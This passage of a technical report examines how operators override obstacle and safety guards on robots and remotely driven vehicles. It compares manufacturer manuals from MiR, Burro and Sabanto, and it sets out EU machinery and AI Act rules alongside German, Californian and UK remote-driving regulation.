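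In a separate test, one experienced operator tightened a bolt by hand control 20 times, as if the powered driver had failed. The operator succeeded 19 times and once didn't notice that the arm had collided with itself, although the screen showed the arm's full posture. The yielding controller limited the force on the bolt and the pipes, but nothing kept the arm from hitting itself. Switching to manual control took 3 to 10 seconds, which was harmless because the arm had already stopped.

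### When the guard blocks the rescue

Clearpath's guard sometimes displays a warning that the robot is too close to an obstacle to be driven, with the instruction "Please disable assisted teleop to recover." Clearpath says this happens mostly at a charging dock, where the robot has to be close to something, but can also happen when the robot is turning in a tight space. Robots also tend to need rescuing in tight spaces.

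A guard that stays on can therefore block the manoeuvre the person took over to make. If a guard after the multiplexer had used the same cautious size values as MARBLE's planner, the supervisor couldn't have driven the Spot through the cave corridor. In the fog, a guard that stopped the robot for every lidar reading might have blocked the ten-minute drive that led to six points.

The guard and the planner often use the same sensors, so a false obstacle that traps the planner is likely to trap the operator too. Feng and colleagues give the example of bushes, which software can classify as obstacles because of their height even though the robot could push through them. In what they call safeguarded teleoperation, the robot suppresses a dangerous command but doesn't suggest another, so an operator facing a false obstacle has no way forward.

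A guard that detects obstacles accurately can still block a usable gap if it represents their shapes too crudely. Schimpe and Diermeyer enclose each parked car in a smooth oval, which simplifies the calculations. An ordinary ellipse that just contains a car 2 metres wide sticks out about 0.41 metres on each side, but their squarer oval sticks out about 0.19 metres. Between two parked cars, this leaves about 0.44 metres more room to drive through, and the guard prevents contact just as reliably.

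The choice of measurement can matter as much as the shape. When WPI-CMU's operator was recovering the humanoid after its forearm failed, the corrected capture point moved back towards the middle of the safe area, but the centre of pressure, another common measure of balance, moved away from it, as if the robot were falling again. A guard based on the centre of pressure could have frozen the robot during the recovery.

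Feng and colleagues say that whether an operator can force a rejected command depends on the implementation and the task. They also describe safety boundaries that nobody can override, but they don't specify which limits should be absolute. Making every limit absolute will eventually strand a robot, but letting the operator cancel them all at once brings back the dangers of an unguarded override.

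### A wheelchair with an override and a dial

Miller (1999), in *Semi-Autonomous Mobility verses Semi-Mobile Autonomy*, describes TinMan, a robotic wheelchair that steered around obstacles for people who couldn't safely drive an ordinary powered one. It often stopped in crowded places or turned away from where the user wanted to go, and it wouldn't move right up to an object. To get past these limits, the user could switch to manual mode by pressing a combination of buttons while moving the joystick.

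The only high-speed collisions Miller knew of happened after users had switched to manual mode to get out of a tight spot. Once free, they forgot to turn obstacle avoidance back on and drove off fast, confident that the chair would steer around a pillar in their path. An operator who is used to a guard may also drive faster than someone who never had one.

Miller's team tried replacing the switch with a dial that ranged from giving obstacle avoidance priority to giving the joystick priority. In between, the chair combined the directions from the joystick and obstacle avoidance according to the dial's setting.

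The dial was sometimes useful in narrow doorways. The software lined the chair up but stopped just short of the opening. With the dial turned slightly towards manual, a firm push on the joystick moved the chair slowly through. The dial worked badly among several obstacles. If the software steered left around something and the user steered right, the two commands could cancel out and the chair would drive straight into it, though at low speed.

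Each situation also seemed to need a different setting, so users had to keep adjusting the dial. That was a serious problem because the machine was meant for people who might struggle with any extra control. The testers Miller mentions were able-bodied, and the paper gives no count of trials or collisions.

Miller then planned to have the chair release the guard automatically. Users stuck in a doorway tended to push the joystick forwards harder and harder, while those who were boxed in moved it almost at random. The software would detect these patterns, give the joystick priority over obstacle avoidance, and restore the guard once the sensors showed that the chair was clear. Miller had no results yet. The plan would address the forgotten switch, but the software could also release the guard for someone who is pushing hard because they haven't noticed a glass door in front of them.

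### Which limits to release, and how far

Lifting a guard for only one object can work better than TinMan's dial. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid has to touch one object and avoid an almost identical one beside it. An operator drives its arms through a virtual-reality headset. A control-barrier filter, placed just before the robot's own controls, keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything in its model of the scene except the switch the operator has selected.

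The researchers tested how narrow that exemption should be by simulating a robot pressing a button with one finger. They ran each method nine times with scripted commands. Five runs avoided forbidden contact with no filter, and six did when the filter exempted the whole button assembly from its collision checks. All nine avoided it when the filter allowed only the fingertip to touch the button. Exempting a whole object can leave the rest of the hand unprotected.

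The test on the real robot used switches that carried no current. The operator worked the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot operated the right switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. Both failures came in rounds where the operator had changed the target.

If the operator keeps pushing against the limit, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for permission to continue. This suits an arm whose return path is known to be clear, but a ground robot that reversed by itself could back into something outside its sensors' view.

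The same kind of exemption could help an operator whose robot has stopped in front of a bush. The operator would mark the bush on the camera image, and the guard would ignore it but still stop the robot for the tree behind it. The exemption wouldn't work in fog, because fog can produce false readings all around the robot.

Releasing the guard only at low speed covers more situations, because the operator doesn't have to identify each false obstacle. At 0.1 m/s, a robot has a hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s. With the delay and reaction time used earlier, it stops in about 15 centimetres instead of 1.9 metres. If the operator mistakes a real wall for a false obstacle, the result is usually a scrape. But low speed doesn't protect a robot on a slope steep enough to tip it while stationary, or keep it from falling if it drives over the edge of a stairwell.

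It makes sense to separate the guards by what they measure. A tip-over or force limit depends mainly on the robot's own motion, so fog and tall grass don't trigger it by mistake. An obstacle stop depends on interpreting the surroundings, which a person may do better. The operator could therefore release the obstacle stop and keep the tip-over and force limits, as in HOUND, where the driver is responsible for avoiding collisions and the guard prevents rollovers.

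Physical limits can also be wrong, for example if a builder calculates them for an empty robot that later carries a load. Or a limit can be too strict for the robot to climb out of a ditch. An expert might then accept some risk of a rollover, but the operator should have to make that decision separately from the decision to ignore a bush.

Drops don't fit neatly into either group. Detecting one takes an outward-facing sensor, but the damage is as severe as in a rollover. A sensor pointed down just ahead of the wheels is simpler than a map of the whole area and can misread the scene in fewer ways, so there is a good case for leaving it on when the obstacle stop is off. If the robot has to go down stairs, though, the operator would need a way to turn off the drop sensor too.

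The release should also end without anyone having to remember to end it. Clearpath's on-screen switch turns the guard off until someone turns it back on, while its game controller turns the guard off only as long as the operator holds down a button. Letting go of the button restores the guard, which would have prevented the mistake behind TinMan's collisions. Holding it through a ten-minute drive in fog would be tiring, so a long release might instead need a low speed limit and a timer that the operator has to renew. If the timer runs out while the robot is still in the fog, the robot should stop and prompt the operator, since restoring the guard would trap it again.

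## What safety rules and manuals require of manual modes

Some robots on sale limit the distance or time for which an operator can override an obstacle stop. Their manufacturers usually make the operator responsible for collisions while the stop is overridden. Laws on machinery and road vehicles also give duties to the manufacturer and the owner, and some restrict what a person may do remotely.

### Three manuals

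MiR makes self-driving carts for factories and warehouses. MiR's *Operating the robot* reserves manual driving for initial set-up, maintenance and deadlocks. The driver is responsible for the safety of people nearby and should avoid driving without a clear view of the robot. In this mode, the robot can enter the map's forbidden zones. It can also hit obstacles even when its protective fields are on. A detected object in these fields should make the robot stop, but if the driver mutes them, the robot won't stop for detected obstacles.

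To take over, the driver turns a key on the robot, which puts it into emergency stop, then selects manual control on a screen and presses a button on the robot. Someone therefore has to be standing beside the robot at the handover. After a short period without input, the robot returns to emergency stop. With a plain priority multiplexer, the planner could start driving again instead.

Burro makes carts that carry loads on farms and in plant nurseries. According to Burro's *Autonomous Operation*, the cameras and lidar don't detect obstacles under manual control, and Burro's *Manual Control* makes the operator "solely responsible for avoiding collisions". When a cart stops by itself, the operator should first find out why and remove whatever is in the way. If the path is clear but the cart still registers an obstacle, the operator can press a button that forces it forward about a metre. The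 operator uses full manual control to steer around an obstacle.

Sabanto fits tractors with an autonomy system that stops the tractor when it detects an obstacle. Someone used to have to visit the field to restart it. Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override* describes a feature, now in beta testing, that lets a remote user restart the tractor after watching live video from the front camera. The override button stays disabled until the video is running. When the user presses it, the system saves images from all the active cameras, records who gave the order, and ignores its existing detections for 60 seconds. By continuing, the user accepts responsibility for telling the tractor that it is safe to proceed.

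| Override | What it releases | What ends it | Where the person has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR manual mode | Forbidden zones, and the protective fields if muted | A short time without input | At the robot to start |
| Burro forward button | Obstacle detection | About 1 metre of travel | At the robot |
| Sabanto remote resume | Detections that already exist | 60 seconds | Anywhere with live video |

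Sabanto's release is the narrowest in that it covers only what the tractor has already detected. But a tractor moving at 2 m/s would cover 120 metres in 60 seconds, and if the user mistakes a person in long grass for a shadow, the system could go on ignoring that person until the time runs out. Burro's release covers every obstacle, but only for a metre, and the operator is close enough to look.

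### Driving with a protection switched off

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets conditions for this kind of driving. It will apply from January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machinery that reaches the EU market before then has to meet a 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

The regulation covers most working robots but excludes road vehicles, aircraft, military and police machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes farm tractors covered by a separate EU law, so it is more likely to apply to a machine like Burro's than to a tractor with Sabanto's system.

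If a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device off, selecting that mode must do four things at once:

1. disable all other control modes
2. allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps holding a control
3. allow them only in conditions of reduced risk
4. prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by triggering the machine's sensors

If a machine can't meet all four, the mode selector has to activate other measures that keep the area safe.

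The first condition rules out letting the planner take over when the joystick stops sending commands, at least while a protection is off. The second legally requires a dead-man control. Burro's on-screen arrows, which the operator has to press and hold, fit this requirement well. A button that sends a robot a metre forward after one press would be harder to justify, unless the builder could show that other measures made up for the missing dead-man control.

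The "reduced risk" requirement doesn't set a speed limit, so engineers usually look to technical standards for one. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robot arms, has long limited the tool to 250 millimetres per second in reduced-speed manual mode, and it requires the operator to hold down an enabling switch. Driverless trucks and carts have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, and a speed that is safe for an arm bolted to the floor may not be safe for a loaded cart on a ramp.

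The regulation also requires that, where a machine has more than one control position, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. On mobile machines, any control that could cause a dangerous movement must return to neutral when the driver releases it, unless it has preset positions. A lever that kept its setting contributed to the Predator crash at Nogales, although the regulation wouldn't cover an aircraft.

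If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Clearpath's driving guard instead turns itself off when it loses a sensor, without stopping the robot. This design might still be legal if the guard is only a driving aid and another device on the robot protects people. A manufacturer would have to establish whether the guard is a driving aid or a protective device before relying on it.

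A manual can pass only limited responsibility to the operator, because control systems must also be built so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Warnings are for the risks that remain after safe design and protective measures. Pushing a joystick the wrong way is a foreseeable error, so a manufacturer would probably need to do more than state that the driver is responsible. It could, for example, set a low speed limit in manual mode.

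### A supervisor may stop the robot but not steer it

The Machinery Regulation treats driving a robot separately from stopping it by distinguishing a driver from a supervisor. Rules on stopping don't cover who may drive the robot, how fast, or what view the driver must have, because a stop control can't steer.

A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or use a remote control. A supervisor watches an autonomous machine from a distance, though not continuously, and can only order it to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The machine may follow these orders only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. It must perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders.

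On this reading, someone who monitors the storeroom robot and sends it to a parking bay is a supervisor. If they pick up a joystick and steer it round a pallet, they become a driver, and the rules for remote-controlled machinery apply. A manufacturer that offers both functions on one screen has to meet both sets of rules.

The supervision rules would be awkward for a robot that explores a mine beyond radio range, because an autonomous machine that needs a supervisory function can't operate while that function is inactive. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", which may allow gaps in contact, but it doesn't specify how long they can be.

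Remote-controlled machines must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a safety-related fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The manufacturer chooses the length of this last limit, a watchdog timeout. An immediate stop can tip a robot on a steep descent, but the regulation also requires braking to be safe for every load, speed and gradient the manufacturer allows. The manufacturer therefore has to soften the stop or exclude such slopes from the robot's permitted use.

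An emergency stop must work in every mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Under the regulation, an emergency stop is "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so having one doesn't allow a manufacturer to leave out an obstacle sensor.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard or override its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on such systems too much. The article doesn't require a way to drive a robot by hand, and a robot that can only be stopped could still satisfy the halting requirement.

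Article 14 doesn't apply to any robot yet. A law the EU adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same law, these rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them. Until they apply, robots in the EU will be subject to detailed rules on stopping and supervision, starting in January 2027, but not to an AI-specific duty of human oversight.

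### Remote driving on German roads

Germany has set much more specific conditions for remote driving. The transport ministry's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), a regulation on remotely driven vehicles, took effect on December 1, 2025 and expires on November 30, 2030. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries, so it doesn't apply to delivery robots on pavements. One planned use, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, is a Berlin car-sharing service that delivers rental cars to customers' doors.

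The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver whenever they are steering it or should be. They must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper, and have held the right class of licence for three years without a break. Their training must cover delay, video faults, workload, and taking over and handing back control. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, and both they and the control station must be in Germany. Before each shift they take a breath test for alcohol, and equipment at the station checks that they are present and paying attention.

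The time for an image to reach the screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle may add up to no more than 0.2 seconds. If the total delay L is longer, the station has to warn the driver and show a lower speed limit:

v_new = v × 0.2/L

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the limit drops to 40 km/h, which keeps that distance the same. If the delay is still too long when the driver reaches 40, the station recalculates from that speed and lowers the limit to 32, then about 26. A link that stays slightly too slow therefore brings the vehicle close to a standstill in steps. The overall maximum is 80 km/h.

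The 0.2-second threshold agrees fairly well with the experiments on delayed driving, but the permitted delay accounts for less than a tenth of the stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s². The regulation therefore requires the station to display the whole estimated stopping distance, including reaction and braking.

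Several other requirements make up for what a remote driver can't see, hear or feel. For a car or van, the forward view must span at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 vertically. The station must play sound from around the vehicle, which the driver can't turn off, and its controls must help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. The vehicle needs automatic emergency braking, and lane-keeping assistance if it uses a motorway.

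If a link needed for remote driving fails, the vehicle must detect the failure and bring itself to a "minimal-risk" state without endangering others, which means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. It must do the same if the remote driver leaves the seat, ignores a warning to pay attention, or presses the emergency button. The watchdog on a simple robot only sets the wheel speeds to zero, but this vehicle needs enough working automation to choose and reach a stopping place, even though a person was driving.

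Remote driving can resume only after someone has identified and fixed the cause. It also can't begin until the system has completed a self-check and found no safety-relevant faults. This kind of condition was missing when TuSimple's crew engaged an uninitialised system.

The manufacturer of the remote-driving equipment writes the safety plan. The keeper trains and rechecks the drivers, maintains the vehicle, and insures both the keeper's own liability and the driver's. The driver is responsible for how they drive, but not solely responsible for having a usable picture or a working brake.

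### California and the UK

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some of the rules took effect immediately and others are being phased in.

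The rules rely partly on a safety case, which the manufacturer has to make. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk. A safety case can account for a particular vehicle's design, which a single national limit on delay can't, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a numerical limit.

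The draft also distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or orders it to reach a stable, stopped condition. Someone controlling the vehicle with a joystick is clearly a remote driver. Waymo's unused option of prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph is harder to classify, because the car would still do the driving, but a person would be prompting it to move where it had stopped on its own.

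The new rules widen collision reporting and require companies to supply data on miles travelled, but mileage can't show how risky remote driving is without a count of takeovers. The California DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules don't change the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which robotaxi companies must also meet.

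In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the UK government to prohibit remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the company has special permission. It also recommended that remote drivers not be liable for problems they can't control, such as a failed connection. These recommendations are not law, but they address a gap in manuals that make the operator responsible without exception.

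### Does a person who can intervene make a robot safe?

A person who can override a robot prevents an accident only if they notice the danger, choose the right response and get the command to the robot in time. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds nine times out of ten when the previous one has. The person would then prevent 0.9³, or about 73%, of the accidents they were there to prevent, leaving more than a quarter.

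The first step failed in MARBLE's cave fall, the second in the TuSimple crash and the third in the Las Vegas shuttle collision. The calculation also leaves out accidents that the person causes, such as the collisions during Tesla's remote takeovers.

The Machinery Regulation and the German rules both allow for human error. The Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration. The German rules require monitoring of the driver's attention, but the vehicle must still brake for obstacles and stop by itself. The three manuals rely much more on the operator being right. That reliance is easier to defend for a slow cart with its driver beside it than for a tractor whose user is looking at a video.

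Removing the override wouldn't solve the problem either, because Sabanto's users need some way to restart a tractor that has stopped for a shadow. Going to the field takes time, and a check there may be no more careful than a good look at the video. Whether a remote override is justified depends on how often users wrongly judge from the video that the tractor can restart, and none of the three manufacturers reports this in its instructions.

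Germany is set to collect some of this evidence. Each keeper of a remotely driven vehicle has to fund or carry out independent research on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers, with yearly interim reports and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. The first final reports can't be due before December 2028, which leaves at most two years to use them before the regulation expires.
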